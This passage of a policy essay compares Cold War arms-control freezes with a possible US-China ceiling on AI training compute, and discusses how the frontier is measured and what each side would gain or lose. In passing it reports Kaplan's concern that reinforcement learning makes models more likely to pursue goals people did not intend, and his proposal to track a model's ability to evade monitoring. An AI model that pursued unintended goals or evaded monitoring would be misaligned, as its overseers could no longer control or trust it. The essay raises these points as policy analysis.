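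The campaign replied that Reagan was counting selectively. The Soviet Union had more and bigger land-based missiles, but the United States had more strategic warheads in total and kept a larger share of them on submarines, where an enemy could not easily find them. Campaigners often quoted Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, who told senators in 1982 that he would not exchange the American arsenal for the Soviet one. They also argued that a halt had to come before cuts, because cuts would achieve little if both countries replaced old weapons with more dangerous new ones.

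Senator Henry Jackson reversed that order by proposing, with the Republican John Warner, a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced" levels. Reagan endorsed their resolution, which used the campaign's most popular word, "freeze", for a policy of building weapons first and freezing later.

Rough parity should have made a freeze easier to agree than in 1964, but it was not enough. Each side in the argument could find a measure that supported its view of whether the existing level was fair. Reagan's government also had a large programme to protect, including the MX missile, a new submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. A freeze at existing levels appealed to voters and many legislators, who did not have to give anything up, but not to the officials who would have lost these weapons.

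### The end of New START

In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year. The offer avoided most of these difficulties because the limits were already equal and it involved no new inspectors. The United States still let the treaty lapse the following February.

The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reviewed the following six months under a headline that translates as "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good". It reported that the United States said it wanted an improved agreement that included China. China has long refused to join such talks while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, but it has been enlarging that arsenal quickly. American officials increasingly wanted enough weapons to deter both rivals at once, and limits designed for two countries did not allow for that.

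Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, offers a harsher explanation. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), he blames an American readiness to use what the state-owned outlet translates as "breakaway nuclear capability". He seems to have meant the ability to quickly add warheads to missiles that carry fewer than they could, which the United States has more room to do than Russia. If so, the offer was less neutral than it looked, because equal limits on deployed warheads restrained the United States, which could have exceeded them faster.

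The treaty's expiry did not immediately lead to a formal replacement or, apparently, to a rush to build up arms. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments discussed a future agreement, but they saw little sign that the governments agreed on what it should contain. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time.

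Official statements became friendlier in November, but none restored a limit. Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization formally regretted that nobody had accepted the offer to preserve the status quo, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). Days later the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, said that a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible, the state agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported. Trump, Putin and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, as Blinova (2026) writes in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*. Much of the public record since February comes from Russian state media, which have an obvious interest in showing Washington as the side that refused.

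### Why they failed

Four obstacles recur in these cases. For each one, the table lists the planned programmes of the government that refused the freeze or, for SALT I, demanded a different rule.

| Freeze | Unequal positions? | Recent build-up by the proposer? | Dispute over inspection? | Programme at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, 1964 | Yes, the US was far ahead | Yes | Yes | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
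| SALT I totals, replaced in 1974 | Yes, the USSR had more launchers | Yes, on the Soviet side | Little, as satellites could count launchers | New American submarines and bombers |
| Brezhnev, 1981–82 | Yes, by NATO's count | Yes | Minor | 572 American missiles in Europe |
| Nuclear Freeze campaign | Disputed | Campaigners had none; Reagan blamed Moscow | Yes | MX, B-1 and a new submarine missile |
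| Putin, 2025 | Equal limits, with China outside them | No | The offer included no inspections | Possible American additions in response to China |

Only the last column has an undisputed and unqualified entry in every row, though Putin's programme was more an option than a settled plan. The success of 1972 also fits this pattern, because the United States then had no missile-building programme to stop. It objected to SALT I's inequality once new submarines and bombers were on the way. Planned programmes may therefore be a bigger obstacle than inequality. The two are hard to separate, however, because a country that has fallen behind will usually be building to catch up. Programmes also do not always prevent agreement. In 1921 three navies gave up ships that were already under construction, because their governments were looking for a way to stop paying for them.

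Inspection looks like the weakest of the four explanations. It may have been decisive in 1964, but Brezhnev's freeze would have failed even with perfect verification, and a lack of verification does not seem to have kept Washington from answering Putin.

A ceiling on training compute would face the worst of these obstacles, because the leading developers are all planning larger training runs and several governments regard those plans as a national interest. A common ceiling at the frontier would at least avoid locking in an inequality, which Moscow objected to in 1964 and Jackson in 1972.

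### What record would count against existing levels?

If two governments will not accept any limit, their refusal to freeze at the existing level doesn't show that another number would have been easier to agree on. Johnson's proposal is an example, because no other limit on strategic missiles was within reach in 1964. The same has been true of Putin's proposal so far.

The cases that count against existing levels as focal points are those in which the same parties rejected or abandoned them and then agreed on something else. The missiles in Europe are the clearest example. Brezhnev offered a freeze, NATO refused it, and the two sides later agreed on zero. Vladivostok is another, although there the existing totals served as the limit until the negotiators found a replacement. The Nuclear Freeze campaign may be a third. The superpowers never adopted its proposal, but in 1991 they signed START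 I, which cut their strategic forces to equal limits. By then the Cold War was ending, so the treaty is weak evidence of what they could have agreed on in 1983.

To test properly whether existing levels are easier to agree on than other limits, someone would have to list every serious proposal to limit a weapon, not just those that became treaties, and note whether it was based on existing levels, equal totals, a percentage cut or zero. The claim would be weakened if governments had accepted the other kinds of proposal more often or more quickly when the stakes were similar. It would also be weakened if freezes had succeeded only where the parties had already finished building or could no longer afford to continue, since the choice of existing levels would then have contributed very little to the agreement.

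## Can anyone say what the current frontier is?

Schelling's two commanders could settle on a river because it was on both their maps and each knew the other had the map. The size of the largest training run is much less public. Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. In December 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of its recent models had needed less compute than outsiders tended to think.

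### The estimates and Anthropic's disclosure

In September 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In October, *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) reported a larger figure from the New York Times, which relied on Epoch's estimates. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was estimated at nearly an octillion (10²⁷) operations. That is fifty million times the 18 quintillion estimated for GPT-1 in 2018, or about 9 × 10²⁶. The public estimate of the largest run had almost doubled within a month, probably because Epoch's September summary did not yet include the new model.

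Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. If a developer publishes a model's parameter and token counts, anyone can estimate its training compute by multiplying them. Where developers disclosed too little for that, Epoch AI has estimated compute from benchmark scores, which assumes that models with similar scores took similar amounts of compute. This method would overestimate the compute of a developer whose methods are more efficient than its rivals'.

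Anthropic's disclosure came on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added on social media that people often overestimate the compute behind its models, according to another Chinese outlet, 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

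The disclosure is compatible with the estimates. Anthropic was describing its own models, while the two largest estimates are for models from xAI and OpenAI. "Most" also leaves room for a few Claude models that used much more than 10²⁶. *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026), so an omission there does not explain why it is low.

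In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, a careful outside observer, accepted that several of Anthropic's Opus 4 models had probably used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. His earlier estimate of about 3 × 10²⁶ was therefore probably at least three times too high for those models. He still thought Anthropic's strongest released models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more than 10²⁶.

An error of that size need not prevent a number from becoming a focal point, because the number only has to be conspicuous. Two governments could both settle on 5 × 10²⁶ because Epoch had published it, even if xAI had really used 4 × 10²⁶. But the leading developer would have more reason to correct some errors than others. It could produce records to prove that a published figure was too low, but keep quiet about one that was too high, since a higher ceiling would give it extra room. Corrections would therefore tend to push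 the ceiling up. Anthropic did volunteer a downward correction, though not during treaty negotiations.

SALT I limited land-based launchers without stating a number, but a compute ceiling would need one because developers would keep training models and have to check each against the limit.

### Models that only their makers have seen

Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic had not released, from August, September and November 2026. As 机器之心 points out, the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. OpenAI had also included an unreleased November model when it published similar data in late November. Neither disclosure included the training compute of these models. Anyone outside the two companies who judged the frontier by public models therefore had an outdated picture of it, and could not tell whether the largest training run had produced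 one of the unreleased models.

The American government could require its companies to report their largest training runs, but the Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe the reports. The American government would face the same problem with runs in China. A public estimate at least gives both sides the same number, whereas a secret figure that one side reveals during the talks looks like a bargaining move.

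But an unreleased model did not necessarily take more compute than a released one. Nesov suggests in a comment in backslashN's thread that the strongest of Anthropic's three models may owe its lead to more efficient pretraining rather than to size. If so, counting internal models would raise a limit on capability considerably but would barely change a compute ceiling.

### What "current frontier" could mean

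Even if both governments had perfect information and agreed to stop at the current frontier, they would still have to decide which training run defined it.

The most capable model is not necessarily the one trained with the most compute. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6 Astra had scored 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Nesov's working figure for the training compute of an earlier version of Fable is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a third of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI also estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

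A run can also be under way when the negotiators meet. According to *GPT 6*, a news log on LifeArchitect.ai, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 March 2026 that the company was training what he expected to be the world's best model, probably GPT-6. If governments had set a ceiling that day at the largest finished run, it would have been about 5 × 10²⁶, but counting the run in progress at its eventual size would have raised it to about 9 × 10²⁶. Hughes and Kato had the same kind of dispute over whether the battleship *Mutsu* counted as finished.

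The frontier figure also depends on which stages of training are counted. Developers seldom publish what share of training compute goes into reinforcement learning. If it took half of the total for GPT-6 Astra, a ceiling based on pretraining alone would be 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's figures cover the final training run but not experiments. With experiments included, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

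Developers also continue training finished models. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with further training rather than a new model. If a treaty counted only the additional training, a company could extend one model indefinitely and stay under the ceiling each time.

Operations also differ in precision. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with less precise 8-bit ones. The 8-bit format is usually twice as fast, but according to Nesov it is 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's Rubin chips. A month of training on the same Rubin chips could therefore count as 4.4 times as many operations in the 8-bit format. A treaty would have to count all operations alike or convert them to one standard.

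The table shows some of the ceilings that these readings would produce.

| Meaning of "current frontier" in late 2026 | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Largest estimate for a released model (GPT-6 Astra) | about 9 × 10²⁶ | 100% |
| The same model without reinforcement learning, if that took half | about 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 50% |
| Largest known run in Epoch's September summary (Grok 4) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 56% |
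| Most capable released model (Claude Fable 5.2), from Nesov's working figure for Fable 5.0 | about 3 × 10²⁶ or somewhat more | 33% or more |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | below 10²⁶ | below 11% |
| A larger Anthropic run, postponed to January 2027, at Nesov's guess | about 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 167% |

The highest figure is more than fifteen times the lowest, a difference of about twenty months of growth at fivefold a year. Each government could choose the figure that suited it and truthfully call it the existing level. Agreeing on a definition before looking at the numbers might not prevent this, because both governments already know roughly which companies each definition would favour.

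### Pretraining loss as a rival measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026 that developers instead compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a 40 per cent chance would have a loss of about 0.92, falling to about 0.69 at 50 per cent.

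*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He acknowledges that publishing such data helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent.

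Under this proposal, developers would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would be a series of stopping points for companies rather than a permanent ceiling between governments. Altman hoped the whole field would agree to them, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

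Loss has an important advantage over FLOP. It falls when a developer adds compute or finds better data or algorithms, so improvements in pretraining would not gradually weaken a limit on loss. Kaplan also considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, he finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on loss and on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The Chinese blogger 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives these values:

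| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models rose from 130 to 140 on the index between versions 3.5 and 3.7, with almost no change in loss.

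Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by adjusting training so that the measured loss looked worse while the model remained just as strong. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will pursue goals people didn't intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

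Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a limit on loss would miss. He studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, scores on Epoch's capability index rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If closed models behave similarly, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do. A real cap would also give companies more reason to improve the later stages of training, so the slowdown could be smaller.

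Kaplan therefore wants developers to track other things, including the capability of the fully trained model, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together these would probably describe the danger better than loss or compute alone. But negotiators would have to agree on several scales instead of one, and set a limit for each.

### Would loss be easier to agree on?

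A measure can track danger more closely than FLOP and still be harder for rivals to agree on. A loss figure means little unless readers know what text it was measured on. OpenAI used a fixed sample from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by the evaluation group METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Anthropic used different data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

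Governments would need a common test, a common way of dividing text into tokens, and some assurance that nobody had trained a model on the test. The choice of text may matter less than expected, since Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and miscellaneous training data. But he studied models whose developers had no reason to manipulate the measurement.

Round numbers are also less natural on this scale. A loss of 0.69 in natural logarithms is one bit, which means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. That could be an attractive place to stop, especially as it falls in the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. But the same model might have a loss of 0.6 or 0.8 on a different text.

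Outsiders would find loss easier to check than training compute once a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model on a test and measure its loss, but nobody can read the training compute directly from the weights. Several leading Chinese developers release their weights and the leading American ones mostly do not, so China's position would be easier to check than America's.

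The frontier in loss moves too, and less predictably than the frontier in compute. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A freeze at the existing loss would have looked very stable in that period, although the models became far more capable. Cotra and colleagues fitted lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. Two years at the recent rate would lower it by 0.31, almost four times the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests the curve's shape may be partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

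FLOP therefore seems a better basis than loss for a single number that governments could agree on, despite the disputes over how to count it. Loss would be more useful as an additional check, particularly on developers who get more from each operation.

### The round numbers already in law

Legislators have published exact thresholds that negotiators could use without knowing anything about secret models. Since August 2025, the EU has presumed that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and is due to take effect in January 2027. Congress could still override both state laws.

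The thresholds in the state laws, like the one in the European law, trigger duties rather than prohibit larger runs, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should update such thresholds as the technology changes. A negotiator who proposed one of them as a ceiling would be using it for a purpose nobody chose it for. That might not matter much, since a precedent can become a focal point even if it was set for another purpose.

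These thresholds have some advantages over the frontier. They do not move whenever a company finishes a larger run, and lawyers have already settled some of the questions about how to count compute. California's definition, for instance, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total and counts integer and floating-point operations equally. Governments could adopt such a definition along with the threshold.

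Anthropic's disclosure makes a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP look more practical, because a company at the frontier of capability had apparently trained most of its 2026 models within that limit. But the ceiling would be only a fifth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4 and about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. An Epoch projection, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, put the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP at 10 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, and the ceiling would prevent anyone from training more models of that size.

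Rounding the frontier to the nearest power of ten would raise the same ambiguity as splitting the difference. The estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶, is slightly closer to 10²⁶ in ordinary arithmetic but much closer to 10²⁷ on a logarithmic scale. American officials might think first of 10²⁶ and European officials of 10²⁵, but neither figure comes from Chinese law. Chinese officials would know both numbers but might reasonably object to treating a Californian definition as the obvious world standard.

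### How far the frontier moves during the talks

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. At this pace, the frontier would grow 25-fold during two years of talks, or between 16-fold and 36-fold across the interval. At the central rate, a frontier of 10²⁷ FLOP when talks began would reach 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the time they ended.

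Growth appears to have slowed recently. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have gone from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, to about 3 × 10²⁷ in September 2026. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is less than a third of that. Developers may have slowed down because they found ways to improve their models with less compute, or there may be larger runs that outsiders don't know about.

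Growth in hardware also gives a lower figure. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, but runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI expects that this limit could slow overall growth after 2027 unless developers use more chips. The table shows what each rate would mean for two years of talks. The third row assumes that "a third" refers to powers of ten.

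| Basis for the growth rate | Growth per year | Growth in two years | Frontier if it starts at 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's trend since 2020 | 5-fold | 25-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Epoch's trend, if runs stopped getting longer | 2.9-fold | 8.5-fold | 8.5 × 10²⁷ |
| From Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra | 1.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |

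The last row depends on just two uncertain estimates. Even so, "the existing level" would nearly triple while the delegates were discussing it.

Talks could also make the frontier grow faster. Suppose the ceiling will be the largest run finished by the day of signature. A company about to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP could continue to 2 × 10²⁷. This would cost roughly another billion dollars at the price per operation in MIRI's estimate, and would double the ceiling for as long as the treaty lasted. The investment would be much more tempting under an own-level freeze, which would benefit only the company's own country, than under a common ceiling, which would give the company's rivals the same extra room for free.

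A developer could set a compute record by wasting computation, so the additional operations need not produce a better model. Under a loss limit, however, a company that wanted a more generous baseline would have to train a model that predicts better, and the talks would speed up the development they were meant to restrain.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem because its cut-off date, 1 January 1967, fell eighteen months before it opened for signature on 1 July 1968, so no government could qualify as a nuclear-weapon state by rushing to test a bomb late in the negotiations. China, the last of the five countries to qualify, had first tested in October 1964. India tested a device in 1974, too late to qualify, and has never joined the treaty, which it regards as discriminatory.

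A common compute ceiling with a past cut-off date would cause less resentment of that kind, because every country would get the same limit regardless of which had trained the largest model. Countries would still have reason to argue over the date, since on current estimates a cut-off of 1 January 2026 would give a ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶ and one of 1 October 2026 would give 9 × 10²⁶. An earlier date would also make the evidence somewhat more trustworthy. Epoch published its figure for Grok 4 when no government was negotiating a ceiling, so xAI had no treaty-related reason to mislead about it.

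The number of countries with nuclear weapons did not change between January 1967 and July 1968, so the cut-off date took nothing away from any country that signed. If delegates fixed a cut-off for compute on the first day and talked for two years, however, the ceiling at signature would be between a third and a twenty-fifth of what developers had reached by then. The freeze would have become a large cut, and companies that had trained bigger models in the meantime would press their governments to move the date. Governments could prevent this by pausing larger runs while they negotiated, but they would need to agree on a provisional ceiling before the talks began.

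## What pushes negotiators above today's frontier?

Even if the United States and China agreed on how to measure the frontier and on a cut-off date, either could argue for a higher ceiling. The leading country may want to keep its lead. Its companies may already have paid for larger training runs, and officials may expect great benefits from them. Inspectors would also find a high ceiling easier to enforce than a low one. Negotiators could answer some of these arguments without raising the ceiling.

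### Who stops and who grows

Suppose Country A's largest training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Country B's used 5 × 10²⁵, a tenth as much. Three simple treaties would affect the two countries quite differently.

| Treaty | Country A | Country B | A's lead in model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling at A's level, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Must stop | May grow tenfold | Ends when B catches up |
| Own-level freeze | Must stop | Must stop | Stays tenfold |
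| Equal ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP | May double | May grow twentyfold | Ends when both reach the ceiling |

With a common ceiling at 5 × 10²⁶, only A has to stop increasing its training compute immediately. If B's training compute grows fivefold a year, B will catch up in about 17 months. Without a treaty, A might have stayed ahead indefinitely, so its government could see the ceiling as favoring B, even though the same limit applies to both. An own-level freeze would remove that worry but keep B behind A.

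An equal ceiling of 10²⁷ would let A train another model twice as large as its last and let B draw level. It looks like a fair compromise, similar to the equal ceilings of Vladivostok, which left both superpowers room to build, but it does little to protect A's lead. At fivefold growth a year, A would reach 10²⁷ after five months and B would reach it 17 months later. With a ceiling of 10²⁸, A would have to stop after 22 months, and B would again arrive 17 months later. Any common ceiling eventually lets B draw level, and a higher one only delays this. A government that cares mainly about its lead therefore has no natural point at which to stop asking for a higher ceiling.

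Even if B matched A's training compute, A would keep any advantage in algorithms or data. A's restraint might also slow B down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) makes this argument about the United States and China. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones (distillation), and they can steal algorithms or whole models. If American companies advanced more slowly, there would be less to copy. However, under a ceiling at the frontier, B could still copy A's existing models, so the argument should reassure A more about being overtaken than about being caught.

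### What Washington and Beijing have said

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Trump rejected the idea the next day, as Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Trump accepted that there could be "guardrails", but said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted some safety measures, provided the country kept its lead. David Sacks, co-chair of a White House science and technology advisory council, told the company leaders they were free to stop building superintelligence themselves.

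If whoever wins AI wins everything, a common ceiling that lets China catch up is worse for the United States than a race it expects to win. Washington should then accept only a limit that preserves its lead, or one so high that it hardly matters. But Trump was answering reporters at a golf tournament, and nobody had asked him about a particular treaty. His answer shows how much he valued the American lead in September, but it is weaker evidence of what he would accept in a negotiation.

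Chinese officials speak more warmly of cooperation but do not endorse a slowdown. Asked about the American calls, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun urged all parties to promote open and inclusive development and criticised fear-mongering and "vicious competition", according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. The article also quotes blunter experts, including Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who said that American companies wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept running.

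They had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei had combined the call for a slowdown with requests for stricter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation by Chinese companies. From Beijing, this could easily look like an own-level freeze with extra restrictions on the follower. Qi also cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that the best American models were only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese ones. If Chinese developers have come this close with much less training compute, American officials may fear that those developers would overtake with equal compute.

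The two governments have made some progress on other questions. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to the channel in late September. When they met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that Xi wanted the two countries to keep the technology under human control.

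The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed to involve humans in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The commitment would not limit training, since an army could comply with it while using a model of any size. The leaders announced no ceiling on training compute. They also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

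### Second place, for how long?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. If they are right, China would reject both a freeze at each country's current level and a common ceiling that it has no means of reaching.

Their remedy is to pressure China rather than offer it a more generous limit. They want the United States to be ready to throttle China's AI development, presumably by restricting its supply of chips, so that Beijing prefers a mutual deal. The threat makes having no deal worse for China, so ceilings it would otherwise refuse become acceptable. The article's subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that Washington would then give up the restrictions as its side of the bargain.

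This could work only if China believed both that the United States would impose the restrictions without a deal and that it would lift them after one. If China expected to face export controls either way, it would have little to gain by signing. The threat gives China another reason to make its own chips, and the more it can make, the weaker the threat becomes.

Some Chinese officials and advisers may also distrust arms control with a stronger rival. Townhall's opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a conversation in which its writer told a counterpart in Beijing how the United States and the Soviet Union had built up nuclear cooperation after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is a single remark by an unnamed person, but it suggests that the precedents Americans find reassuring may not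 reassure the Chinese.

A time limit would answer part of the objection, because Goldstein and Salib say only that China would refuse *permanent* second place. Suppose A and B froze training at their own levels for one year and then adopted a common ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A would keep its tenfold lead for that year, and B would know when it could start to catch up. At the growth rate used above, B would match A about 29 months after signing, rather than 17.

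B would worry that A might refuse to move to the second stage. The treaty could address this by making the common ceiling take effect automatically, so that A could delay it only by withdrawing. But a time limit cannot satisfy a country that wants to keep its lead permanently. It helps only if A's government thinks two or three more years of lead are worth having, or now fears AI more than China.

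### Equal limits and unequal chips

A common ceiling would allow B to train larger models but would not give it the chips to train them. To complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four months, a developer would need almost 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed, or about 120,000 at a more realistic 40 per cent. If American export controls kept every Chinese company well below that number, the common ceiling would in practice resemble an own-level freeze.

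Suppose that B could gather only 20,000 H100s in one place. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would take two years to complete 5 × 10²⁶ operations and four years to complete 10²⁷. Raising the ceiling from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ would let A double its training compute within months, but B could not use the increase soon. The apparent compromise of 10²⁷ would therefore mainly benefit A, which already had the chips.

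It isn't clear how scarce chips will be in China. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are as fast as H100s and have more memory. If Nvidia delivered them and one company used a twentieth of them to train a single model, it could complete 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about five months.

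That article considers a policy of selling chips to China while keeping the American advantage in computing power fixed, by tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own. This would resemble freezing each country's hardware at its own level, although it would fix the ratio between their computing power rather than the amount each has. Chinese negotiators might accept the chips, but they would hardly regard a permanent American advantage as equality.

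In *Back to the Future*, Rhodium Group distinguishes two approaches to chip controls. A "freeze-in-place" policy holds China to a fixed standard of chip while US chips improve. A "sliding scale" lets China buy better chips over time but keeps them behind the best. Under a fixed ceiling on training compute, a sliding scale would gradually become less of an obstacle, because developers can make up for slower chips by using more of them or training for longer. Washington had not settled on an approach by early December 2026. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes the choice as one between transactional dealing with China and strict enforcement, and expects something in between. Chinese negotiators therefore could not know how soon their developers could reach a common ceiling.

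Access to chips is the most obvious side concession the United States could offer China. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States agreed not to fortify its western Pacific islands. China might similarly accept inspections, or a slower path to the common ceiling, in return for chips. The United States could deliver them in instalments to sites that inspectors already monitored, and stop if China broke the agreement.

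Offering China chips would also let it catch up, so an American government that mainly wanted to protect its lead might prefer to offer lower tariffs instead. If it mainly feared losing control of AI, it might reasonably offer monitored chips.

### Money spent and benefits expected

Companies usually commit to buildings, power and chips long before a training run begins. Li Yong, a trade researcher quoted by Qi, dismissed the call for a slowdown as a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them a decisive edge. But a company with huge investments could just as well oppose a ceiling, because it needs larger models to justify what it has spent.

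No ceiling would let the company recover money it has already spent, so strictly speaking that sunk cost is no reason to prefer one number to another. The company would lose only the difference between what its data centre would earn by training a larger model and what it would earn from the best use still allowed. That difference may be modest, because a cluster built for a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP could instead train four models at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, or answer customers' questions with existing models. Battleship hulls were much harder to repurpose, though the Washington treaty let the navies convert a few into aircraft carriers.

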